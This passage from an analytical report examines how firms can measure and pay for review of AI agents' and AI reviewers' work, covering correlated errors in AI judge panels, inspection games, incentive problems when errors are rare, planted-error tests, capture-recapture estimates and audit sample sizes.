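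Other panels have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed it because the models that erred usually chose the same wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three AI models was less accurate than the best model on every set of tasks, by up to 14.7 percentage points.

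These results don't contradict Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, which compares large groups with small ones, not with their best member. A firm can use its best reviewer only if it knows which one that is. Kohli picked the best model using the correct answers, which slightly overstates its accuracy, and different models came first on different sets. To find its best reviewer, a firm would need to test the candidates on a sample of its own changes with known outcomes. Without such a sample, a panel at least protects the firm from relying entirely on a bad reviewer.

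### What effective votes leave out

The effective-votes figure shows how much a firm overestimates its evidence when it counts nine verdicts as nine independent opinions, but not whether the panel is accurate or worth its cost. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports both effective votes and accuracy for several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
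|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models had the highest accuracy but the fewest effective votes, because the few errors they made overlapped heavily. On a different set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better than the three leading models (71.3% versus 68.0%), so a firm can't choose a panel by effective votes or by reputation alone.

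The figure also combines two kinds of overlap that can have opposite effects. Suppose the billing firm requires both reviewers to approve. If their errors overlap only on good changes, with a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer repeats some of the first one's false rejections instead of adding new ones, and saves $5.08 per change. If their errors overlap only on bad changes, the second reviewer loses $3.30. Li and Hai's model keeps these two correlations separate and also includes each reviewer's error rates, the correlation between each pair and the costs that determine the threshold.

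The number of effective votes is also an average over all cases, but an extra vote matters only when the panel is nearly tied. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The number of effective votes hardly changed (2.61 to 2.57), but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

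All of the improvement came from the 16% of programs on which the models had split four to three, because changing one vote can't reverse a larger majority. When Shu ran the tests only on those programs and let the result overrule the majority, accuracy rose to 85.6%. Testing only the close votes is useful if each check is expensive and the firm has to keep its panel. A firm that can drop the panel has more accurate options, since the best single model was right 87.2% of the time and the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time. However, the tests had an advantage because they came from the same set that defined which programs were correct.

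### What agreement and disagreement reveal

A unanimous verdict is less reassuring when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If three billing reviewers approve a change and their errors are independent, the chance that the change is bad is about 0.06%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance rises to 0.42%, seven times as high. In Kohli's first test, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

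Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous one when reviewers overlap more on bad proposals than on good ones. Independent reviewers of a good proposal will usually include someone who raises a mistaken objection, so nine approvals out of nine may mean that a shared blind spot has misled all of them. In one of Li and Hai's examples, eight approvals out of nine are better evidence of quality than nine.

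Some disagreement is normal in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will almost always be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. If a panel disagrees less than independent reviewers would, its members may be making the same mistakes, though easy questions and differences in accuracy can also reduce disagreement.

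A firm can count how often two reviewers disagree without knowing which changes are bad, but the count is a poor measure of the most costly overlap, which is on bad changes. Two independent billing reviewers would disagree on 18.7% of changes. With a correlation of 0.6 on both good and bad changes, they would disagree on 12.6%. But if they overlapped only on bad changes, the rate would be 18.1%, because bad changes are so rare. The firm could easily miss the drop from 18.7% to 18.1%, even though that overlap is enough to make the second reviewer cost more than it saves.

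## What makes reviewers check carefully

How carefully reviewers choose to check depends on what they stand to lose from a missed error and how often they expect to find one. The calculations so far leave out this choice by treating each reviewer's detection rate as fixed or dependent only on the time available.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this decision with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else is following the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to 1960s work on arms control. Von Stengel (2014) lists later uses, including tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

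Suppose a contractor runs the billing firm's coding agent and an engineer at the firm reviews its changes. The contractor can test a change, which costs s, or skip the test, which costs nothing but produces a bad change. The engineer can check the change, which takes time and effort worth c, or approve it without checking. A check catches a bad change with probability d and never rejects a good one. If the engineer catches a bad change, the contractor pays a penalty P. If a bad change gets through, the engineer loses B, perhaps through blame or a night spent fixing the damage.

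If the engineer checked everything, the contractor would always take care, which would make checking pointless. But if the engineer then stopped checking, the contractor would always cut corners, and checking would be worthwhile again. If neither testing nor checking is too expensive, the only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning each side varies its choice unpredictably.

Let y be the share of changes that the engineer checks. The contractor will vary its choice only if testing costs the same as the expected penalty:

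s = ydP, so y = s/(dP)

Corner-cutting is the only source of bad changes here, so the rate of corner-cutting is the error rate q. The engineer will vary between checking and not checking only if a check costs as much as it saves:

c = qdB, so q = c/(dB)

The contractor's costs therefore determine how often the engineer checks, and the engineer's costs determine how often the contractor cuts corners. The formula for q gives the engineer's break-even rate, with B in place of the firm's loss.

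The table uses a testing cost of $40, a checking cost of $20, a detection rate of 80%, a penalty of $200 and a $500 loss for the engineer.

| | Starting values | Penalty doubled | Engineer's loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes on which the contractor cuts corners | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Changes the engineer checks | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 changes | 40 | 45 | 20 |

Doubling the contractor's penalty halves the checking needed to deter the contractor, so the engineer checks less. Corner-cutting doesn't fall, and more errors escape. Doubling the engineer's loss halves corner-cutting, even though the engineer checks no more often than before.

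These results assume that each side knows how the other behaves and adjusts to it. A contractor that doesn't notice the drop in checking may well be more careful after the penalty rises. The game also leaves out honest mistakes. If more than 5% of changes were bad even when the contractor took care, the engineer would have reason to check all of them.

### Committing to an audit rate

The outcome changes if the firm can announce a rate of checking and keep to it. Suppose it commits to checking 26% of changes, chosen at random. Cutting corners then costs the contractor $41.60 on average, slightly more than the $40 cost of testing, so the contractor always takes care. The engineer's average cost falls from $25 per change, most of it from escaped errors, to $5.20. A larger penalty also becomes useful, because doubling it means the firm needs to check only slightly more than 12.5% of changes.

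Avenhaus and colleagues call this *leadership*, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy. Von Stengel likewise finds that an inspector gains by committing to the equilibrium rate of checking, because the other side then obeys the rules.

The commitment is hard to keep because once the contractor always takes care, checks never find anything, and the engineer is tempted to skip them. The firm can have a program choose which changes to check and block each one until the engineer records a verdict, but the choice has to be unpredictable. Von Stengel studies a game, first analysed by Dresher, in which the inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. If the firm likewise fixes the number of audits each month, a contractor that can count them will know when none are left.

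An engineer can record a verdict without reading the change carefully, so the firm has to reward or observe the effort itself to get careful checks.

### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that getting reviewers to check carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves. When the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets nearly the same results as one who checks carefully. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

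A simple version of the argument has three steps. The firm can't see effort, so it pays the engineer a bonus whenever a change turns out to be correct after review and any repair. A check raises the chance of that by qd. The engineer will therefore check only if the bonus is at least

c/(qd)

If the error rate halves, the bonus has to double, and the firm pays it on almost every change. The table shows the firm's cost per change if an escaped error costs $20,000 and a repair costs $100. The last column shows what review would cost if the firm could see the engineer's effort and pay $20 for it.

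| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed | No review | Review with bonus | Review if effort is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $312.50 | $1,600 | $634 | $346 |
| 4% | $625 | $800 | $783 | $183 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $200 | $2,536 | $61 |

A firm that relies on this bonus would rather have the agent that is wrong 8% of the time than the one that is wrong 4%. With the best agent, it should give up on review, even though a $20 check would save it $159 on average. Wharton lists similar responses to the paradox: delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In a parallel result, Colliard and Zhao find that better AI raises the pay needed to stop people from free-riding on it.

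Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/q. More elaborate rules based on accuracy might cost less, but the payment still grows without limit as q approaches zero.

That proof holds the number of proposals behind each payment fixed, but a firm can save a lot by raising it. With the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the firm could offer one bonus for 100 changes without an escaped error. An engineer who checked nothing would earn it 37% of the time, and one who checked everything would earn it 82% of the time. A bonus of about $4,420 would make checking worthwhile and cost the firm about $36 per change, compared with about $2,500 for separate bonuses. But a careful engineer would still lose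 the bonus 18% of the time, and would have no reason to keep checking once an escaped error was found. The firm would also have to find escaped errors, which may take months.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and rewarding the reviewer for finding them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of changes and pays slightly more than $500 for each one the engineer catches, the expected reward is slightly more than the $20 cost of a check, however rarely the agent itself is wrong. The firm also has to pay for making the planted errors, and the engineer mustn't be able to tell them from real ones. The paper's experiments simulated reviewers who respond to incentives exactly as the theory predicts, so the results don't show how people would behave.

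Directing the engineer to the riskiest changes also helps. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The agent described earlier is wrong on 4.1% of payment calculations but only 0.5% of changes overall. If the engineer can't tell the changes apart, the bonus has to be $5,000 on every change. If the engineer reviews only the payment calculations, which are a tenth of all changes, the bonus has to be about $610 on each.

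The paradox arises only if the firm can't see the engineer's effort and the engineer cares only about pay. A firm can often see some effort, such as whether the engineer ran the code, and many engineers would check without a bonus because they care about the result. Wharton says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the contracting model doesn't test that claim.

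Even well-motivated reviewers may check too little if they misjudge the AI, as in the experiment where an AI reviewer received a false error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always raises their total output, because they can safely spend less time on each project. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

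People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even after using it. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can move a worker straight from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked.

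### Attention when errors are rare

Incentives aren't the only reason reviewers miss rare errors. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

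In this report's terms, d fell from 93% to 70% as q fell from 50% to 1%. Escaped errors still fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%, a twelvefold reduction, but a fixed detection rate would have given a fiftyfold one. A firm that measures d on a test set in which half the changes are bad may therefore overestimate it.

Researchers have since found the effect with letters, baggage scans, skin lesions and road hazards. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested it in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. The clinic's readers had missed 30% of the cancers, while the six radiologists missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast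 cancer cases*. Some of this gap may come from other differences between ordinary work and a research session.

Rare kinds of error may be especially easy to miss. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer could similarly catch most errors while missing nearly all of one rare kind.

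Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often miss them by responding too quickly, and that they catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. A short period for withdrawing an approval might help if reviewers miss problems through haste, but shorter review sessions seem more promising if their attention wanders.

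Making people search for longer has mostly failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Rewards have worked better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets reduced the effect, which suggests that incentives and attention aren't entirely separate problems.

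Becker and colleagues also improved detection by making targets seem more common. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of the Ts in these ordinary searches when the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments showed that this worked because people came to expect more targets, and that it mainly helped them find the kind of target used in the extra searches. Planting arithmetic mistakes may therefore do little to help an engineer notice a missing security check.

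These were mostly quick searches of images, and reading a software change is slower and more complicated. The evidence on people reviewing AI output is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues observed that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm, and spending less time on safer cases can be sensible. Qi and Wang cite a more worrying study from 2023, in which wrong AI output led radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

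### When reviewers rely on each other

Adding a reviewer can also lead a firm's existing reviewers to put in less effort. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that nuclear security guards may become less vigilant if they assume that someone else will stop an intruder.

Suppose the billing firm's agent is wrong 10% of the time, and an engineer again loses $500 if a bad change gets through. A check costs the engineer $20 and catches 80% of errors, so it prevents an average loss of $40 (0.1 × 0.8 × $500). A single engineer therefore checks every change.

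Now suppose that two engineers review each change separately, both must approve it, and each loses $500 if an error escapes. If one engineer checks, the other's check matters only when the first misses an error. Its value falls to $8, which is less than it costs. In the equilibrium where both engineers behave alike, each checks a share z of changes such that

qdB(1 − dz) = c

With these numbers, z is 62.5%. Each of the two engineers catches half of the errors, and together they catch 75%, fewer than one engineer would catch as the only reviewer. Three engineers together catch only 65%. The engineers' mistakes are independent, so this is a separate problem from correlated errors.

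The firm can restore the effort by holding each engineer responsible for their own verdict. If an engineer loses $500 for approving a bad change even when a colleague catches it, a check is worth $40 whatever the colleague does. Both engineers then check everything and together catch 96% of the errors. To do this, the firm has to record each verdict separately and trace each error it finds to everyone who approved the change.

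Blind review removes one reason to skip a check by hiding reviewers' verdicts from each other. An engineer who knows that a careful colleague has approved a change should put the chance that it is bad at about 2%, which is too low to justify another check. Even when the verdict is hidden, an engineer may still rely on a colleague who is known to be reviewing the same change.

Experiments on double-checking have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the unsuccessful version as two searchers working together on the same task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a screener's workload didn't detect more than having two people screen each case. Double-checking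 can therefore be a reasonable choice, but these results don't show how much effort each person made. A pair may also do badly because both overlook the same things.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

In the inspection game, more corner-cutting gives the engineer more reason to check, which limits the corner-cutting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, describe how the opposite could happen in scientific peer review. If AI makes it easy to write papers that look good to reviewers, submissions rise. Overworked reviewers then check less carefully, which makes such papers even more rewarding to write.

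In the model, authors write either papers designed for acceptance or riskier exploratory ones. Reviewers either check carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality, with or without AI. The table shows the authors' rewards in one numerical example, where an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Paper designed for acceptance (costs 0.1) | 45% accepted, net reward 0.35 | 65% accepted, net reward 0.55 |
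| Exploratory paper (costs 0.2) | 65% accepted, net reward 0.45 | 45% accepted, net reward 0.25 |

Authors do better writing papers designed for acceptance once more than 25% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better reviewing superficially once more than 50% of authors write such papers. The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states, with either exploratory papers and careful reviews or papers designed for acceptance and superficial reviews. Which state it reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts.

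The acceptance rate is 65% in both states, so a conference couldn't tell them apart by counting papers. The second state produces 40% less scientific value if a paper designed for acceptance has 60% of the value of an exploratory one, but it produces more if that figure is 120%. The model therefore shows how a decline could sustain itself, but not that one is under way.

Some of its premises have support. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, without human help. About one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers reporting experiments that never took place.

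A conference stuck in the worse state could pay for careful reviews. In the example, a reward above 0.2 per review is enough, and it doesn't have to be permanent. If 80% of authors and reviewers have adopted the worse practices, a reward of 0.3 eventually brings enough of them back for careful review to continue without the reward. If the conference stops paying before then, the worse practices return.

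The conference could instead hire extra staff to review a random share of submissions carefully, but that share would have to exceed 75%, because careful review only lowers an author's chance of acceptance. The billing firm could deter its contractor by checking just over 25% of changes because it fined the contractor for each bad one it caught. If authors who designed papers for acceptance also lost half the value of an accepted paper when they got a careful review, covering just over a third of submissions would be enough. But a conference could hardly impose such a penalty, because writing a paper to please reviewers isn't misconduct.

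## How to test a review layer

A firm needs to measure how often its own proposer and reviewer make mistakes before it can apply the break-even formula. Most of these measurements rely on *audits*, thorough checks by someone who hasn't seen the reviewer's verdict. An audit costs far more than an ordinary review, so a firm can usually audit only a sample.

### The proposer's error rate

The firm should estimate q first, because q determines how many audits the later measurements will take. It should sample at random from everything the agent submits, because a sample of changes that someone had doubts about would make the agent look worse than it is.

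If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 audits will find about 50 bad changes, which gives a 95% confidence interval for q of 3.7% to 6.5%. The billing reviewer breaks even at 0.98%, so even 200 audits with ten bad changes (2.4% to 9.0%) would show that review is worth its cost. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time is harder to judge, because five bad changes in 1,000 audits give an interval of 0.2% to 1.2%, which includes the break-even rate.

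Auditors' false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If auditors mark 1% of good changes as bad, the better agent will seem to be wrong 1.5% of the time instead of 0.5%, and the firm will pay for reviews it doesn't need. Rechecking every change they mark as bad would remove many of these mistakes with little extra work, because there are few such changes.

Automated tests also need to be checked. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review modules written in Verilog, a chip design language, and used a simulator to decide which modules were faulty. Six of the 120 modules judged faulty actually worked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed.

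### The reviewer's detection and false-rejection rates

The firm can use the same 1,000 audited changes to test the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer judges all of them without seeing the audit results, and rejects 40 of the 50 bad changes and 95 of the 950 good ones. The estimates are then 80% for d (interval 66% to 90%) and 10% for f (interval about 8% to 12%). Across that range of d, the break-even rate varies only from 0.87% to 1.18%, so 50 errors are enough to justify reviewing this agent's work, but too few to choose between a reviewer that catches 80% of errors and one that catches 70%.

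Checking only the changes that the reviewer rejected can't reveal what it missed, though it saves money. The table shows two situations in which the rejections look the same.

| Per 1,000 changes | q = 5%, d = 80% | q = 10%, d = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Good changes rejected | 95 | 95 |
| Bad changes approved | 10 | 60 |

The firm can tell these situations apart only by auditing approved changes. It finds out whether most rejections were right when it tries to repair the rejected changes, so it can limit its audits to the 865 that were approved. If it audits 300 of these at random and finds three bad ones, there are probably about nine among all 865, which makes d about 82%. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, the true value of d for those 1,000 changes could be anywhere from about 65% to 93%.

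A firm can also look for missed errors in its own history. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the change was merged. The other half surfaced later, and the researchers traced each one from its repair back to the change that introduced it. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had pointed out but only 64.2% of those that surfaced later. A firm that tests its reviewer only on errors that people caught will therefore tend to overestimate d.

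Even the second group includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Many of the changes also predate coding agents, so the results may not apply to an agent's errors. Yang and colleagues recommend that firms build a test set from their own code. In their results, detection fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code repositories, partly because more of the bugs there could be seen only by looking beyond the changed lines.

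The result also depends on what counts as catching a bug. For bugs found after merging, the same reviewer's detection rate was 36.2% if only its first comment counted and 68.6% if its first ten did. A firm should count the comments its engineers would read and act on.

### What planted errors can and can't measure

When errors are rare, collecting enough natural ones takes too long. Finding 50 errors by the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time would take about 10,000 audits. With *planted errors*, the firm can run the test immediately. It chooses the number, type and severity of the errors, knows the right answer in every case and can give several reviewers the same test. It can also mix the planted errors into normal work at a low enough rate that errors stay rare, as the breast-screening researchers did with their test cases, provided it removes them before they take effect.

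The reviewer also needs to see unaltered changes, because a reviewer that rejects everything would find every planted error. In Mahmud's main test, which used equal numbers of correct and faulty modules, the 12 models missed 59 faulty modules in total but rejected 325 correct ones. The false-rejection rate ranged from 2% to 59%.

Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had both a real AI mistake and a planted one, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real errors but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so the miss rate on planted errors was about a third of the real one. One possible reason is that a planted error often changes a single visible symbol, while an AI's own mistake is in code that it wrote to look right. The false-rejection rate was almost the same in both tests because they used the same correct modules.

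Replanting the agent's own past mistakes should make the test more realistic, but not fully realistic, because the firm knows only about mistakes that somebody found, and these are probably easier to spot than the rest.

The firm should also check whether the reviewer identifies the actual error. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in Mahmud's test, rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. If an engineer repairs only what the reviewer points to, the other faults will remain.

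Comparing explanations with the planted errors takes time, so researchers often use AI models to do it. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) includes a way to check these AI judges. The judges had to look in the reviews for the real planted defects in each of 47 documents, along with six defects that didn't exist. A judge that credits a reviewer with finding a nonexistent defect is too lenient.

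### Two tests of AI peer reviewers

Two studies of AI systems that review scientific papers show how much the results of a planted-error test depend on its design. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types, each at three levels of severity. They made three altered copies of each paper, with one error of each type per copy, and kept an unaltered copy to measure false alarms. A panel of three AI models decided which errors each of 12 reviewer systems had found.

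The next table gives the average detection rates, leaving out two small open models that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations, machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers, machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics, astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
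| Mathematics, machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General, astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General, machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, but the trend was statistically significant only for citations in both fields and for numbers and mathematics in machine learning. General errors don't follow the scale because the subtle ones were mostly typos, which are easier to notice than a method that contradicts the results. A billing firm that planted many typos would learn little about how often its reviewer catches expensive errors.

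Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% of them because it always opened the cited papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, several systems did as well as Skepthical without reading the cited papers, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better.

The model and its instructions affected detection as much as the type of error did. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised the detection rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. A new prompt is therefore reason enough to measure d again.

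Most of the systems had low false-alarm rates, but Zubeldia and colleagues measured these as a share of the reviewer's comments, which isn't the same as f. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and about three were clearly false. If one false comment were enough to send a paper back, those three could have sent back up to a fifth of the papers.

A human check of one paper suggests that the AI panel credited slightly too many detections. The person and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, and in the other five the panel credited a detection that the person rejected.

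*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and left evidence elsewhere in each paper that contradicted the error, so that a careful reader could find it. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures.

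Alharbi didn't grade the errors by severity, but detection rates varied widely by error type. When the models were given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of invalid statistical claims and 36% of contradictory numbers, compared with 28% and 1% for Qwen. Neither model ever detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising, which could change a paper's conclusion. The models found fewer errors overall when they were also given the figures.

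The best systems in the first study found over 70% of the errors, while the models in the second found 12%. The studies used different models, instructions and errors, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. But a gap this large means a firm can't rely on a detection rate from someone else's test.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two reviewers check the same work separately, you can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch and see what share of the next catch is marked. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

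If the reviewers' misses are independent, the second reviewer finds the same share of the first one's errors as of all errors. The estimated total is therefore

(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Suppose a batch of billing changes contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60. The table compares independent reviewers with reviewers who miss the same errors.

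| | Independent | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 36 | 48 |
| Found by at least one | 84 | 72 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 75 |
| Estimated number still hidden | 16 | 3 |
| Actual number still hidden | 16 | 28 |

When the reviewers share blind spots, they find fewer errors between them, but they appear from the formula to have found nearly all the errors. This is a serious problem for AI reviewers. If their hidden scores had the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, both would find about 46 of the 100 errors, and the formula would give an estimated total of 79.

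The bugs that Yang and colleagues collected show the same problem with a human and an AI reviewer. By design, people had caught half of the roughly 1,000 bugs before merging. Claude Opus 5 caught about 719, including about 398 that people had caught. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 903 bugs. People and the AI together had found 821, which would leave 82 still hidden, but the true number was 179.

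More reviewers allow better estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find or how good testers are. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate. Analyzing types of error separately may also help. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions detected errors in astrophysics citations and numbers almost independently, but their detections overlapped more for other errors.

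The firm must remove false alarms before using the formula. If each reviewer in the independent case also reported ten imaginary errors that the other did not, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 136. The method also fails if one reviewer finds nothing. *Context Engineering* describes a case in which one reviewer found no errors and the other found 12, and uses a corrected formula to estimate a total of 12. But that formula gives 12 whenever the reviewers find 0 and 12 errors, however many they both missed. A firm whose reviewers tend to fail on the same cases should treat the estimate as a minimum.

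### Comparing work with and without review

Separate estimates of q, d and f leave out some practical effects, such as failed repairs or engineers writing less carefully because a reviewer will check their work. A randomised comparison measures the combined effect. The firm randomly assigns changes to review or no review, then audits the final versions without telling the auditors which were reviewed. It can hold back the unreviewed changes until after the audit so that known errors don't take effect.

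*Counting the Bandages* proposes this design for measuring the benefits of AI assistance, but it works just as well for review. The comparison gives the average time or money saved by the faster workflow and its *excess escaped errors*, the difference between the two groups' shares of bad final outputs. Dividing the average saving by the excess gives the break-even loss per error. A workflow that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if an escaped error causes a loss of less than 600 minutes.

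The table shows what the billing firm should expect to find if its estimates are right.

| Effect of dropping review | Agent wrong 5% of the time | Agent wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per change, before escaped errors | $18.50 | $15.35 |
| Extra escaped errors per 1,000 changes | 40 | 4 |
| Error cost at which the choice flips | $463 | $3,838 |
| Changes needed in each group | about 280 | about 2,900 |

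Each escaped error costs the firm $2,000, which is between the two agents' break-even points, so review pays only for the first agent. The last row gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in escaped errors. Good agents require a larger sample because both groups contain so few errors.

The audit doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses the same share of errors in both groups, it can't create a false difference between them, but it makes a real one look smaller. If it found only half of the first agent's escaped errors, the flipping point would double to $925 and review would look less valuable than it is.

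How the firm summarises the results also matters. In the METR trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI on a typical task, but Lijo's reanalysis of the same 246 tasks found that total hours rose by 24%. A firm that pays for hours should use the second figure. The data were also consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A firm that wants to know which changes benefit from review should therefore define risk groups in advance and randomise review within each one.

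Random assignment can also hide a change in the proposer's behaviour. If the contractor from the inspection game knows that half of its changes will go to review, it may take care with all of them. The comparison would then understate the effect of removing review completely. Assigning whole teams or months to each workflow would reduce this problem but leave the firm with fewer independent units to compare.

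### How many clean audits justify dropping review

A firm that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work needs good evidence that q is below q*. If q were exactly q*, the chance of k audits in a row finding no errors would be (1 − q*)^k. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which means that

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q*) ≈ 3/q*

This gives the 305 audits mentioned earlier for the billing firm. If the auditors find only 80% of errors, the firm needs about 380 clean audits.

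Even a good agent can easily fail this test. One that is wrong 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through 305 audits without an error, while one that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. A plan that allows one error needs about 480 audits and raises the first agent's chance of passing to 31%. The firm should choose its plan in advance, because if it kept auditing until it got enough audits in a row without an error, even a bad agent would eventually pass.

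The firm can recover the cost of the audits quickly. At $20 each, 305 audits cost $6,100. Dropping review for the better agent saves $7.35 per change, so the firm breaks even after about 830 changes. The result applies only to the current version of the agent and the kind of work in the sample.

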